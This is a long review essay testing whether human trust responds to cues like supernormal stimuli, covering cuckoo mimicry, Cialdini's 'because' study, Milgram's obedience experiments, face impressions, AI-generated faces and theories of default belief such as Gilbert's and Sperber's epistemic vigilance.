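A fake can work without being supernormal. In exaggeration, the fake has more of some cue than the real thing and so draws a stronger response. In mimicry, the fake is close enough to pass for the real thing, as when people take an AI-generated face for a photograph. In mismatch, which doesn't require a fake, a cue no longer carries the information it used to, but animals or people still respond to it as before. For example, a high price may be a fair sign of quality in most shops but a poor one in a shop that marks up everything for tourists.

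Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and the eggs mimic the host's. According to Ayala's summary in *Articles Alert*, a 1988 study by Brooke and Davies found that cuckoos lay better-matching eggs when the host species is better at telling eggs apart. Hosts that reject badly matching eggs leave the better copies to hatch, so the cuckoo's eggs come to look more like theirs. A cuckoo gains nothing from an egg more striking than the host's own, and would probably be worse off.

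The cuckoo chick is a better candidate for exaggeration. Ross-Smith lists its large, colourful gape and intense begging calls as a natural supernormal stimulus, though she also points to contrary work. The calls are hard to classify because a single cuckoo chick can sound like a whole brood of reed warblers, which exaggerates the call of one warbler chick but mimics the sound of a full nest. The same nest also shows mismatch, since loud begging no longer indicates how much food the parents' own young need.

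Hosts can evolve over generations to reject foreign eggs, and individual birds can learn what their own eggs look like and throw out those that differ. Holen and colleagues modelled the contest in 2001 and found that the parasite can exaggerate its signal only up to a certain strength, above which the host can use the signal to identify the intruder.

Mimicry, exaggeration and mismatch call for different defences. Closer inspection helps against mimicry, because a copy may have flaws. Against exaggeration, a host needs an upper limit, above which it treats a cue as a warning. Neither defence helps much against mismatch, because the cue is genuine and may be at an ordinary level, so the only remedy is to rely on something else. For example, listening for flaws in a caller's voice can help a bank customer detect an impostor, but it doesn't protect against a real bank employee who is sincerely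 wrong.

### From eggs to human appetites

Barrett argues that animals encounter supernormal stimuli mostly when experimenters build them, whereas humans build their own, "from candy to pornography, from stuffed animals to atomic bombs". In an article for The Scientist, she compares human troubles over food, sex and territory with those of female chickadees, which prefer undersized males wearing pointed caps to fitter males without caps.

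Food is her most plausible case. Sugar, salt and fat were worth seeking when they were scarce, and a factory can put more of them into a snack than any fruit or nut contains. This is Staddon's explanation applied to people. But people eating a lot of junk food doesn't establish it, because junk food is also cheap, easy to find and heavily advertised. A test would need to raise one ingredient from its natural level to well beyond it, keep everything else the same, and measure how much people ate. The amount would probably peak at some level, since even people who love salt will leave a soup that is too salty. If a snack appeals mainly because it combines fat and sugar, as natural foods rarely do, it also differs from a giant egg, which is just larger than a normal one.

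Researchers have measured more about attractiveness, though not always the right thing. Costa and Corazza (2006) compared 776 painted and drawn portraits with photographs of people of the same sex and similar age, and found that the artists had made the eyes and lips larger and rounder. When 42 art students drew themselves, they did the same. This shows that artists exaggerate these features, but not that viewers prefer the result or where such a preference would stop. Doyle and Pazhoohi tested preference more directly by asking people to judge bodies. Their participants found surgically enlarged breasts more attractive than natural ones regardless of size, which size alone can't easily explain. The evidence from both studies consists of drawings and ratings, and someone may rate a picture highly without acting on it.

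People can also resist a visual trick when the judgement matters to them. *Humans are not fooled by size illusions in attractiveness judgements* (2014) tested illusions in which an object's surroundings make it look larger or smaller than it is. Whether people saw the illusion depended on what they were judging, and it did not mislead their judgements of attractiveness. The researchers conclude that the psychology of the person receiving a signal is unlikely to be a fixed constraint, at least when choosing a mate.

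Barrett's wider cases are mostly conjecture. Calling an atomic bomb supernormal requires naming the natural object it exaggerates and the response it strengthens, then showing that the response increases with the exaggeration. A history of arms races does not establish this, because governments also build bombs out of calculation, rivalry and fear of other countries' bombs.

Barrett writes that recognising a supernormal stimulus is the most important step towards resisting it, and that the picture of a bird on a bright blue fake egg can help people exercise self-control. If she is right, knowledge can interrupt the response, which counts against the response being fixed under the test of contrary information.

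To show that confidence is a supernormal cue for trust, a researcher would have to raise a speaker's confidence above the level of well-informed, honest people, keep the content the same, and find that belief still went up. Showing that confident speakers are more persuasive than hesitant ones would not be enough, because both may be within the range that listeners normally meet. If listeners instead began to suspect that they were being sold something, their trust would have peaked at a lower level of confidence.

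## Human cues that are said to trigger trust

Cialdini begins his case for a human "click, whirr" response with a friend's jewellery shop in Arizona. The friend couldn't sell some turquoise, so she left a note telling her head saleswoman to halve the price. The saleswoman misread the "½" as a "2" and doubled it, and all the turquoise sold. Cialdini describes the buyers as betting that a high price meant good quality. He also describes a tyre company whose misprinted coupons offered no saving but drew as many customers as correct ones.

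Both stories support the weak form of the claim but provide little evidence for the strong form. The turquoise sold in a full shop at the peak of the tourist season, and nobody knows how it would have sold that week at half price. The customers with the useless coupons may have missed the contrary information, rather than ignored it, because they didn't read the coupons closely.

### A reason that contains no reason

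Cialdini's experimental evidence comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. The experimenter gave no reason, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and had either 5 or 20 pages to copy. The request counted as small if the other person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as large if they had fewer.

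| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small request | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large request | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

Cialdini gives figures only for small requests and concludes from them that the word "because" triggered compliance just as cheeping triggers a turkey's mothering. He adds, though, that Langer's other findings show people behaving less mechanically. With large requests, the empty reason worked no better than no reason.

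Langer and her colleagues had predicted this. They thought people had learned a script for favours, which is to agree if the person asking gives a reason, whatever the reason is. Once the favour takes some effort, people start considering the reason. On this theory, the response is learned and depends on context, so it fails two of the five tests.

A second experiment suggested that people with different experience have different scripts. The researchers posted a pointless five-item questionnaire to 40 Manhattan physicians and 40 people from the telephone directory. Some cover letters had a form the researchers considered normal, either a polite request with a signature or a blunt demand without one. The others had a polite request without a signature or a demand with one. Physicians returned 55% of the questionnaires that came with a normal letter and 32% of the rest, while people from the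 directory returned 20% and 37%, respectively. Langer and colleagues suggested that office workers were used to a different kind of memo, but they thought of this only after seeing the results.

The photocopier groups were small too, and the gap between 60% and 93% is a difference of five people. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) calculates that this 33-point difference has a standard error of 14 percentage points (the standard error is roughly how far off chance would typically put such an estimate). He also estimates how much more the empty reason helped with small requests than with large ones, with a standard error of 19 points. So the table is weak evidence both that "because" triggers anything and that its effect disappears when the favour is large. The size of the favour clearly did matter, since people refused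 about 17% of small requests and 70% of large ones.

Even the psychologist Daniel Kahneman has misremembered the study. The linguist Mark Liberman quotes him in Language Log's *Generalization and truth* (2009) as writing that people rejected the bare request and accepted almost anything that sounded like an explanation. But over a third of people agreed to the bare request, and half of those given the empty reason refused. Liberman also suggests that the empty reason was so odd that people may have granted a small favour out of pity, or to avoid arguing with an idiot, which would mean they were paying close attention to what was said.

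Later experiments have given mixed results. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) reports approaching people at copiers with reasons of different quality and failing to reproduce the original result. Fewer people gave way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick", although both requests contain the supposed trigger. Langer and her co-authors replied that people "are sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is much closer to the weak form of the claim than to a fixed response like the turkey's.

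Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018) knew of only one published direct replication when they wrote *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*. That replication reproduced the main effect, with an empty reason raising compliance by the equivalent of 0.67 standard deviations and a real reason by 0.69. However, its researchers had excluded 34 of their 163 participants. Two looser replications found smaller effects, and in one of them the effect was no weaker for large requests than for small ones.

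Heino and colleagues then ran their own test, sending daily text messages to remind 280 students at Finnish vocational schools to wear activity monitors. Half the students got reminders that gave a reason beginning with "because", and they wore the monitors no longer than the others. These students had already agreed to take part, and a text message is easier to ignore than a stranger standing at a copier. The trial therefore shows only that the effect does not extend to every request.

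An empty reason may well help someone who wants a small favour, but these experiments measured only compliance. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) came closer to measuring belief by testing people's trust in answers from language models. The kind of explanation given with an answer made little difference until people could compare several answers. They then trusted answers with an explanation more, but a false explanation made them trust an answer less, so the content of the reason evidently mattered.

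### Orders from an authority

In the early 1960s, the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter order volunteers to give a man electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The shocks supposedly rose in steps from 15 to 450 volts, but the man was an actor and received none. In the best-known versions, about two-thirds of the volunteers went to 450 volts. Noba offers this as an example of uncritical trust in authority and mentions the experimenter's laboratory coat, which makes the coat sound like a sign stimulus, similar to the robin's red feathers.

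However, obedience varied widely across versions of the experiment in which the experimenter was equally official. In his book *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram reports that 30% of volunteers went to the end when they had to press the man's hand onto a metal plate. About a fifth did so when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and a tenth when two other supposed volunteers refused to go on. When two experimenters gave contradictory orders, nobody reached the end. When someone else pressed the switch and the volunteer only assisted, more than 90% continued.

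*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of Milgram's obedience experiment, with 740 volunteers, and found that 43.6% went to the maximum shock level. Eight features of the situation affected the outcome, including how directive, legitimate and consistent the experimenter was, how far away he stood, and how close the volunteer was to the man receiving the shocks. Authority evidently has a large effect, but the response depends on a combination of situational features.

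The two-thirds figure also partly reflects how the experiment was designed. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how psychologists tell the story, cites historical work suggesting that Milgram refined his procedure until it produced high rates of obedience. The obedience was still real, but it shows the effect of a carefully constructed situation, of which an official manner was only one part.

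Milgram's volunteers look most like the goose in their response to contrary information, since many of them heard the man protest and continued anyway. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, 2022) says there is clear evidence that they were aware of his plight and sensitive to it. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* mentions several possible reasons they continued, including that people tend to carry on with something they have started. But *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* treats inner conflict as a typical part of obedience. A person in conflict has registered the contrary information and may still act on it, and many of the volunteers did so by stopping.

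Milgram himself proposed that volunteers entered an "agentic state", in which they saw themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer responsible for their actions. Of all the explanations, this is the closest to Cialdini's comparison of automatic responses to a tape being played. Birney notes that researchers increasingly find Milgram's explanation unconvincing.

A rival account, called engaged followership, is that volunteers continued because they identified with the experimenter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Not Obedience But Followership* summarises the psychologists Reicher, Haslam and Smith's case for it. Some of the support comes from how volunteers responded to the experimenter's script, which had four increasingly forceful prompts for anyone who hesitated. The last was "You have no other choice, you must go on." In *In Their Own Words*, Burger,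 Girgis and Manning (2011) examined a partial repeat of the experiment and found that nobody who heard this last prompt continued. If a command were a sign stimulus, a stronger one should have worked better. The evidence is imperfect because only the most reluctant people heard the fourth prompt.

Hollander and Turowetz (2017) questioned the engaged followership account after studying 91 recorded interviews conducted minutes after Milgram's sessions. According to The Psychologist, a British magazine, fewer than a quarter of the obedient volunteers mentioned the importance of the experiment, and only six of all 91 people used the word "science" or "scientific". In *A truth that does not always speak its name*, Haslam and Reicher (2018) answered that volunteers had said they trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm, and argued that this was compatible with engaged followership.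 Hollander and Turowetz (2018), who had argued from the start that several processes produced the obedience, replied in *Multiple compliant processes*.

The interviews may not settle the dispute, since people who have just obeyed such orders have a strong reason to excuse themselves. But if the volunteers trusted the experimenter to prevent serious harm, they were right, because nobody received a shock. That kind of trust is a judgement about the experimenter and his university, not a reflex triggered by his coat. It can still be mistaken, and a person with bad intentions could exploit it.

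Noba also describes an advertising study that measured belief more directly. More than 400 children aged 8 to 14 watched commercials for a model racing set. Those who saw a famous racing driver endorse it became convinced that he was an expert on the toys. The driver's fame changed what they believed about him, but the children had little other information, and a racing driver might well know something about model cars.

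### Judging a face in a tenth of a second

Faces fit the comparison better, because people form impressions of strangers very quickly from appearance alone. Willis and Todorov (2006), in *First Impressions*, showed people photographs of strangers for 100, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds and asked them to judge traits such as trustworthiness. Judgements after 100 milliseconds correlated strongly with those other people made with no time limit. Extra time did not significantly increase this correlation, though it made people more confident.

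A fast, automatic judgement is not necessarily fixed. It may be learned, and careful thought may override it. Fluent readers recognise a familiar word in a fraction of a second, although they had to learn to read. Evans and Stanovich (2013) describe rapid mental processes as supplying a default response that stands unless slower reasoning intervenes. Similarly, the psychologists Chaiken and Ledgerwood hold that people tend to rely on shortcuts unless they are both motivated and able to think carefully.

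Noba's examples of human fixed action patterns blur this distinction. One is that people open their own mouths while feeding a baby. Another is that they are less critical of medical advice from a doctor than from a friend who read a magazine article. Trusting the doctor may take no thought, but it is a sensible habit, and most patients would stop if the doctor were obviously drunk.

Experience also affects how people judge faces. In *Individual differences in trust evaluations are shaped mostly by environments, not genes*, Sutherland and colleagues (2020) compared identical and non-identical twins. If genes explained why people disagree about which faces look trustworthy, identical twins should agree with each other much more than non-identical twins. The researchers found that the differences came mostly from each person's own experience, not from genes or a shared upbringing. Twin studies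 explain only differences between people, so a tendency that everyone shares, such as trusting a smile, could still be inborn.

Other information can outweigh the impression a face gives. In *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games with or without Information about Past Behavior*, Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues (2012) had people decide how much money to entrust to a partner who might return some of it. Partners with trustworthy-looking faces attracted 42% more money when investors had only the face to judge by. When investors also knew how partners had behaved in the past, the advantage shrank to 6%. A real sign-stimulus response should have weakened less, although the face still had some influence even when investors had a much better guide.

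How trustworthy people look is only weakly related to how trustworthy they are. *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo et al., 2022) combined earlier studies and found a correlation of about 0.14 between the two, so looks accounted for about 2% of the variation in trustworthiness. The impression also depends on the photograph. *Misleading First Impressions* (Todorov and Porter, 2014) found that, for a variety of social judgements, ratings of different photographs of one person could vary as much as ratings of different people.

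### Are synthetic faces supernormal?

For *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), Nightingale and Farid asked 223 people to rate faces for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale. Real faces averaged 4.48 and synthetic faces 4.82, so the synthetic faces count as supernormal by a narrow margin.

Nightingale and Farid suggested that people rate synthetic faces as more trustworthy because they look more like average faces, which people tend to trust more. Sofer, Dotsch and colleagues (2015) had already tested a similar idea in *What Is Typical Is Good*, using a series of faces that ranged from unattractive through typical to very attractive. Ratings of attractiveness kept rising beyond the typical face, but ratings of trustworthiness peaked near it.

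Averageness may itself be a cue that a computer can exaggerate, since few real people look as average as a blend of thousands of faces. But a designer who makes a face more typical to make it more trustworthy soon reaches the average and can go no further, whereas a gull's egg can keep getting bigger until the gull can't sit on it. If averageness explains the result, the third of a point that Nightingale and Farid found may be near the limit of what this method can achieve.

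Newer work has looked more at mimicry than at exaggeration. *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller and colleagues, 2023) found that people judged white AI-generated faces to be human more often than photographs of real white people. The least accurate participants were the most confident. *On the realness of people who do not exist* (Tucciarelli and colleagues, 2022) found that knowing some faces were artificial reduced people's trust, so contrary information made a difference here too. All three studies used an older kind of image generator, and current ones may produce different ratings. The rating task also didn't test whether a synthetic face next to a statement makes people more likely to accept it.

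### A picture of watching eyes

A picture of a pair of eyes is the nearest human equivalent of a cardboard gull's head. In *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006) put a picture above the honesty box for drinks in a university coffee room. Over ten weeks, they alternated images of eyes with images of flowers. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes.

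That experiment covered one coffee room, with five weeks for each kind of picture. Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017) combined the later experiments on generosity and found that pictures of eyes and similar cues did not increase it (*Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*). Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019) found that pictures of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour, such as littering and theft, by about 35% (*Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?*). Both conclusions could be right, since people may care more about getting caught misbehaving than about looking generous.

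The effect may also wear off. Sparks and Barclay (2013), in *Eye images increase generosity, but not for long*, found more generosity after a brief exposure to the eyes but not after a longer one. Habituation, which was Schleidt's explanation of the turkeys, could explain this difference. Even a strong effect would have been poor evidence about belief, because the picture affects how honestly people behave when they feel watched and doesn't make them trust anyone.

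None of the four candidate cues passes all five tests. The effect of exaggerating a cue is the least studied, because most experimenters only compare the cue's presence with its absence and never strengthen it beyond its normal range.

| Candidate | A single cue suffices | Context matters little | Experience matters little | Contrary information does not stop the response | Exaggerating the cue strengthens it |
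|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty reason | Perhaps, for small favours | No, the size of the favour matters | Probably not | No, a poor reason lowers compliance | Untested |
| Authority | No | No | Little evidence | Mixed, as many continue despite protests | Probably not |
| Trustworthy-looking face | Yes, for a first impression | Mixed, as the photograph matters | No, for differences between people | No, a known record outweighs most of the effect | No, trust peaks near the typical face |
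| Watching eyes | Mixed | Mixed | Probably not, as the effect may fade | Little evidence | Untested |

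## Whether people accept what they are told by default

A laboratory coat, a kind face or a picture of eyes can affect how people treat someone before that person has said anything. Some psychologists have proposed that the statement itself is a more basic trigger for belief. If understanding a sentence were enough to make someone believe it, any intelligible claim would trigger belief much as the red patch on a parent gull's bill triggers pecking in a chick.

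Default acceptance means provisionally accepting a statement unless something prompts doubt, so a person who is already suspicious can withhold belief. The American psychologist Daniel Gilbert went further and argued that everyone, even someone already suspicious, must first believe a statement and can doubt it only afterward, with extra effort.

### Believing first and doubting later

Gilbert took his theory from a disagreement between two seventeenth-century philosophers. Descartes thought the mind could hold an idea without judging it, and then decide whether it was true. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea already meant accepting it, and that people rejected false ideas in a separate, later step.

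Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, compare these theories to two libraries. Descartes's librarian reads each new book and pastes a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on nonfiction, so a book with no tag is one she hasn't read. Spinoza's librarian tags only the fiction. This saves her work, but a new novel she hasn't tagged yet looks like nonfiction. If nobody disturbs the librarians, both will sort their books correctly. An observer can tell the systems apart only by interrupting them, because Spinoza's librarian will then mistake new novels for nonfiction, while Descartes's will say that she doesn't know yet.

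The researchers therefore interrupted people. They told 35 students that they were learning Hopi words and showed them statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", usually followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded just after this label, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. In a second experiment, 20 students watched smiling men on a screen and learned from a label whether each man was really happy. When a tone sounded in this experiment, they had to identify its pitch. Afterwards, the researchers asked the students which statements had been true and which smiles sincere.

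| Share correctly identified | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True word meanings | 55% | 58% |
| False word meanings | 55% | 35% |
| Sincere smiles | 60% | 65% |
| Insincere smiles | 65% | 35% |

Interruption impaired the students' memory of which statements were false, but not of which were true, as Spinoza's theory predicts. Guessing "true" when unsure does not explain this result, because when students mistakenly thought they recognised a new statement about Hopi, they called it false more often than true.

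For half of the smiles, the label came before the face, so the students knew in advance that a smile was insincere. This didn't help them, and Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to choose to start from disbelief. This claim is the part of the theory closest to a fixed response, but it rests on very little data. The analysis included 18 students, and each saw only one interrupted insincere smile with the label first and one with the label second. Comparing 18 answers with another 18 could easily miss a real benefit from the warning.

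In a third experiment, without interruptions, thirty students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then judged statements about it. They correctly rejected 83.1% of false statements they were seeing for the first time, but only 75.5% of those they had speed-read a few seconds earlier. They did better on false statements they had already judged once instead of only reading. Reading without judging evidently made falsehoods a little more believable, though the students still rejected most of them.

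The first two experiments tested what people remembered about labels, which is not quite the same as what they believed, and none of the three tested whether people would act on a falsehood. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, tested decisions by having participants act as trial judges. Participants read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime sound worse and the other milder. Half the participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers. They recommended an average of 5.8 years in prison when the false statements made the crime sound milder, and nearly twice as long when they made it sound worse. Participants who could ignore the numbers recommended 6.0 years in the first case and 7.0 in the second. In another experiment, time pressure led people to use false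 information when deciding how much they liked a student.

This is the best evidence for Gilbert's theory, because the participants acted on statements they knew to be unreliable. *Belief*, a philosophical paper, cites such results to defend Spinoza's view. It argues that information people accept while distracted functions as real belief, because they later draw conclusions from it.

### Why presuming honesty usually pays

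Timothy Levine, an American communication researcher, set out a milder account in 2014. According to his truth-default theory, people normally assume, without thinking about it, that others are honest, and become suspicious only when something prompts them to. This may be an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or the known facts, or a warning from someone else. Levine's theory is about detecting liars, whereas Gilbert's is about how the mind handles sentences, so Levine could be right even if understanding a sentence does not require believing it.

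People are poor at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined the results of many experiments and found that people judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies correctly. Experimenters typically use equal numbers of truths and lies, which gives an overall accuracy of 54%, barely better than tossing a coin. Outside the laboratory, the mixture is different. Let h be the share of statements that are honest. The accuracy of these ordinary judges is then

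0.61h + 0.47(1 − h)

whereas someone who believes everything is right whenever the speaker is honest, so her accuracy is simply h. She does better than the ordinary judges as soon as h exceeds about 0.55. If nine statements in ten are honest, she is right 90% of the time and they are right about 60% of the time.

Most statements probably are honest. In a survey of American adults that Levine helped to run, about 60% said they had told no lies the previous day, and a small minority told nearly half of all the lies, though people who lie often may also have answered the survey dishonestly. Gilbert and colleagues also concede that tagging only the fiction works well mainly in a library with more nonfiction than fiction. Presuming honesty among mostly honest people is therefore not credulous, because a speaker's likely honesty is evidence for what he says.

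The share of correct judgments doesn't measure how much harm the mistakes do. If nine in ten speakers are honest, believing by default is the better policy only when believing a lie does less than nine times as much harm as doubting an honest person. That condition usually holds in ordinary conversation. But if a woman gets a call about her savings from someone who says he works for her bank, she could lose all of them by believing a liar, and would lose only a few minutes by hanging up on an honest employee and calling the bank back. Believing by default could therefore do her serious harm on such a call, even if it usually serves her well, unless high stakes make her more careful.

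### Repetition and ease

People also rate a statement as more likely to be true when they have encountered it before. In a 1977 study by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, students rated plausible statements in several sessions some weeks apart. Their ratings of repeated statements rose, whether those statements were true or false.

The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take this ease, which psychologists call fluency, as a sign of truth. Repetition and clear wording both increase fluency. Fluency is often a reasonable cue. A mountain has one correct height and countless incorrect ones, so a figure someone hears repeatedly is more likely to be right than one she has heard once. But fluency stops being informative when a liar repeats a claim or, as Maynard argues, when a machine writes equally fluently whether or not it is right.

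Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that seeing a falsehood twice made students rate it as truer, even when they showed on a separate test that they knew the correct answer. One of the falsehoods was that a sari is the short pleated skirt that Scots wear. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) list several later studies with similar results, and note that people tend to underestimate how much repetition affects their own judgements. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square*, found that repetition makes even highly implausible statements seem truer.

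Repetition seems to work as a cue despite contrary information, which is one of the five tests of a fixed response. But people can rate a repeated claim higher and still disbelieve it, for example by moving from "definitely false" to "probably false". These experiments show that repetition still has an effect when people know better, but not that it overrides what they know.

### Claims that people reject at once

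Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) pointed out in *Believe It or Not* that Gilbert's Hopi statements told students almost nothing when they were false. If a student learns that a twyrin is not a doctor, it could still be anything else. All she can do is remember the original statement and that it was false, and an interruption may make her forget that it was false. But many everyday statements are informative even when false. Someone who learns that George does not own a television can infer something about him, perhaps that he is bookish, and remember that instead.

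Hasson and his co-authors repeated the interruption experiment with 20 students and statements about people in photographs. When knowing that a statement was false revealed little about the person (as with "this person drinks tea for breakfast"), interruption made students misremember it as true, as in Gilbert's work. When knowing that it was false was informative, interruption had no such effect. The difference suggests that the original result depends on how people store a certain kind of sentence rather than on automatic belief in every sentence.

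In their second experiment, 16 students read a statement about a man and then decided whether a string of letters was a word. After reading that he thinks things turn out for the best, for example, they might see "optimist". People recognise such words faster when the idea is already in mind. The students took 626 milliseconds when they knew the statement was true, 721 when they knew it was false, and 698 when they had not yet learned which it was. If people believed every statement until they had reason to reject it, the students should have been about as fast when they did not yet know as when they knew the statement was true. The sample was very small, but statements not yet marked true or false are the right test, because the students had no reason yet to disbelieve them.

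People can also quickly reject claims that contradict what they know. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) gave people claims that they could check against firm knowledge, and found that people rejected the false ones efficiently even while distracted. They also had people answer yes-or-no questions that didn't depend on whether a sentence was true, such as whether a word was spelled correctly. People were slower to answer "yes" when they read a false sentence. They had no reason to check the sentences, so the checking seems to have been routine, and fast enough to interfere with the task.

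*Plausibility matters* (Vorms, Harris and colleagues, 2022) revisited the Hopi experiment in a preregistered study that added a comparison between plausible and implausible statements. Gilbert's effect did not hold for the implausible ones. An earlier summary of the work, *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (Vorms, Harris and Hahn, 2019), reported that people more often mistook falsehoods for truths when the statements were plausible, and truths for falsehoods when they were implausible. This is hard to reconcile with Spinoza's view that people at first accept every statement they understand, but it fits the idea that they briefly check plausibility before accepting a statement.

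One line of research makes the opposite criticism of Gilbert, that people believe more than his account predicts. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, adapted the crime reports into recordings in which a man and a woman took turns speaking, and told participants which of the two gave false information. Some of the 74 participants also had to count forms of the French verb *avoir* as they listened. Participants judged the criminal more severely when the false statements made him sound worse, and the effect was about as large without the counting task as with it (0.57 and 0.48 standard deviations). In Gilbert's account, interruption stops people from taking the second step, doubting what they have heard. If false statements influence undistracted people just as much, the effort of doubting can't be the main explanation.

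Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2020), in *Is justice blind or myopic*, gave a similar task to mock jurors and professional judges. Neither having to account for their decisions nor years of experience as a judge reduced the effect.

Part of the reason may be that it is harder to discard a detail from a story than an item from a list. When Pantazi and colleagues presented the statements separately in another experiment, as Hasson and colleagues had done, the false ones had much less influence. A false detail in a narrative helps to explain the details around it, so someone who rejects it has to make sense of the rest again. Experiments with isolated sentences may therefore make people look more sceptical than they are when they listen to a salesman or a witness.

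People probably don't automatically believe everything they understand, because plausibility and prior knowledge affect how they receive a statement from very early on. But they have a strong tendency to take in plausible statements, and labeling a statement "false" doesn't remove all of its influence.

### Checking the source and the claim

In 2010 the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and several colleagues argued that humans must have mental processes that check information and its sources. They called these processes epistemic vigilance. They reasoned that communication is useful only if people can believe much of what they hear, but that someone who believed all of it would be easy to exploit.

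According to Sperber and his colleagues, hearing someone speak sets off two processes at once. The listener works out what the speaker means, which requires her to treat the statement for the moment as worth taking seriously, and she monitors it for reasons to doubt. If she finds none, she accepts it. They compare this to walking down a busy street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide with them on purpose and walk without much thought, but they watch other people closely enough to step aside for someone who isn't looking.

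One set of checks concerns the speaker, who has to be competent (in a position to know) and benevolent (intending to tell the listener the truth and not to take advantage of her). Both can vary with the subject. The woman who gets a call from her "bank" might judge the caller competent because he knows her recent payments. But a thief with her records would know them too, so this knowledge is no evidence of his benevolence.

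A listener can also compare a claim with what she already believes. If the two conflict and she has little confidence in the speaker, she can reject the claim. If she trusts him and is unsure of her own belief, she can change her mind. The choice is harder when she is sure of both her belief and the speaker, because she must then give one up. Suppose a caller asks her to move her money to a new account. If she is certain that banks never ask this and also certain that the caller is from her bank, she must either give up her belief about banks or conclude that he is not from one. A conflict between a claim and her beliefs can therefore lower her trust in the speaker as well as her belief in the claim.

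Finally, a speaker can offer an argument to a listener who doesn't trust him enough to take his word. The listener then needs to check whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. A mathematician can use a proof to convince a rival who dislikes her, because the rival can check each step himself. Accepting a conclusion this way is not epistemic trust, although it often depends on trusting someone for the premises.

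Maynard points out that this system checks for reasons to doubt but not for reasons to trust. A source that gives no sign of incompetence or bad intentions can therefore be accepted without having shown that it deserves to be. Sperber's account and Levine's are similar in this respect, since both allow the listener to accept a claim when nothing seems wrong and withhold belief when something does. The disagreement is over how much checking goes on the rest of the time. Sperber and his colleagues think it runs constantly in the background, and Hugo Mercier, one of the co-authors, later used the idea to argue that people are generally hard to fool. Pantazi, Klein and Kissine (2024), in *The Achilles' heel of the truth bias*, instead suppose that vigilance takes effort and is therefore exceptional, and that acceptance is "a strong default option".

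### What young children believe

Children depend on other people for much of what they know, and they have had less time than adults to learn whom to doubt. If acceptance is an inborn response that experience later refines, children should show it most clearly.

By the age of four, children are already selective about whom they believe. Koenig and Harris (2005) showed preschoolers two people naming familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. The two then gave different names for an object the children had never seen. Four-year-olds preferred to ask the person who had been right and to accept her answer. Three-year-olds did not reliably do so, but they did favour a speaker who had named the objects correctly over one who had only said that she didn't know.

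Three-year-olds seemed much less vigilant in a study by Jaswal and colleagues (2010). An experimenter hid a sticker and told some children that it was in one place when it was in another. The children searched where she had said, found nothing, and still believed her on later rounds. She misled other children by placing an arrow on the empty spot instead. They were also fooled at first, but soon learned to look in the other place. So three-year-olds can learn that a clue is misleading and act on it, but they seem to have particular trouble doing so when the clue is something a person says. In a second study, children were more likely to be misled when they could see the speaker as well as hear her.

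This is some of the best evidence for comparing belief with a sign-stimulus response. The cue is specific, the response persists after repeated failure, and seeing the speaker strengthens it. But the sticker task was harder than Koenig and Harris's, in which a child who doubted one of two sources could believe the other. A child alone with a deceptive adult has to reject what he hears and then do the opposite, which is perhaps also ruder. The sticker experiments may partly measure how willing a small child is to go along with an adult, though the arrow came from the same adult.

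The differences between three- and four-year-olds also suggest that this trust becomes more selective with age. Gull chicks similarly become choosier about which heads they peck after a week of feeding. Experience and brain maturity both increase with age, so comparing age groups can't show which one is responsible.

### When a warning comes too late

Adults can become more vigilant when they have a reason to. Pantazi and colleagues used the recorded crime reports again and promised some of their 72 volunteers a bonus of 5 euros per report for proposing a fair sentence. False statements in the reports made one criminal look worse and excused the other. Volunteers who were not offered the bonus judged the first criminal about 0.7 points more severely than the second, on scales that ran to 7 or 10. Among those who were offered it, the difference disappeared.

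An online experiment with 287 people then varied when participants learned of the bonus. The gap between the two criminals was 1.14 points among people offered no bonus, 0.47 among those told of it before listening, and 1.25 among those told after listening but before judging. The late offer therefore didn't reduce the gap. People who received it presumably wanted to be accurate as much as those told earlier, but they had already mixed the false details with the true ones.

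Knowing beforehand helped people, which counts against Gilbert's suggestion that they can't start from disbelief, and his 18 answers are weak evidence for it. The labels also worked better than one might expect from the effect on sentencing. Across the online experiment, people later remembered only 26% of the false statements as true, compared with 17% of the true statements as false.

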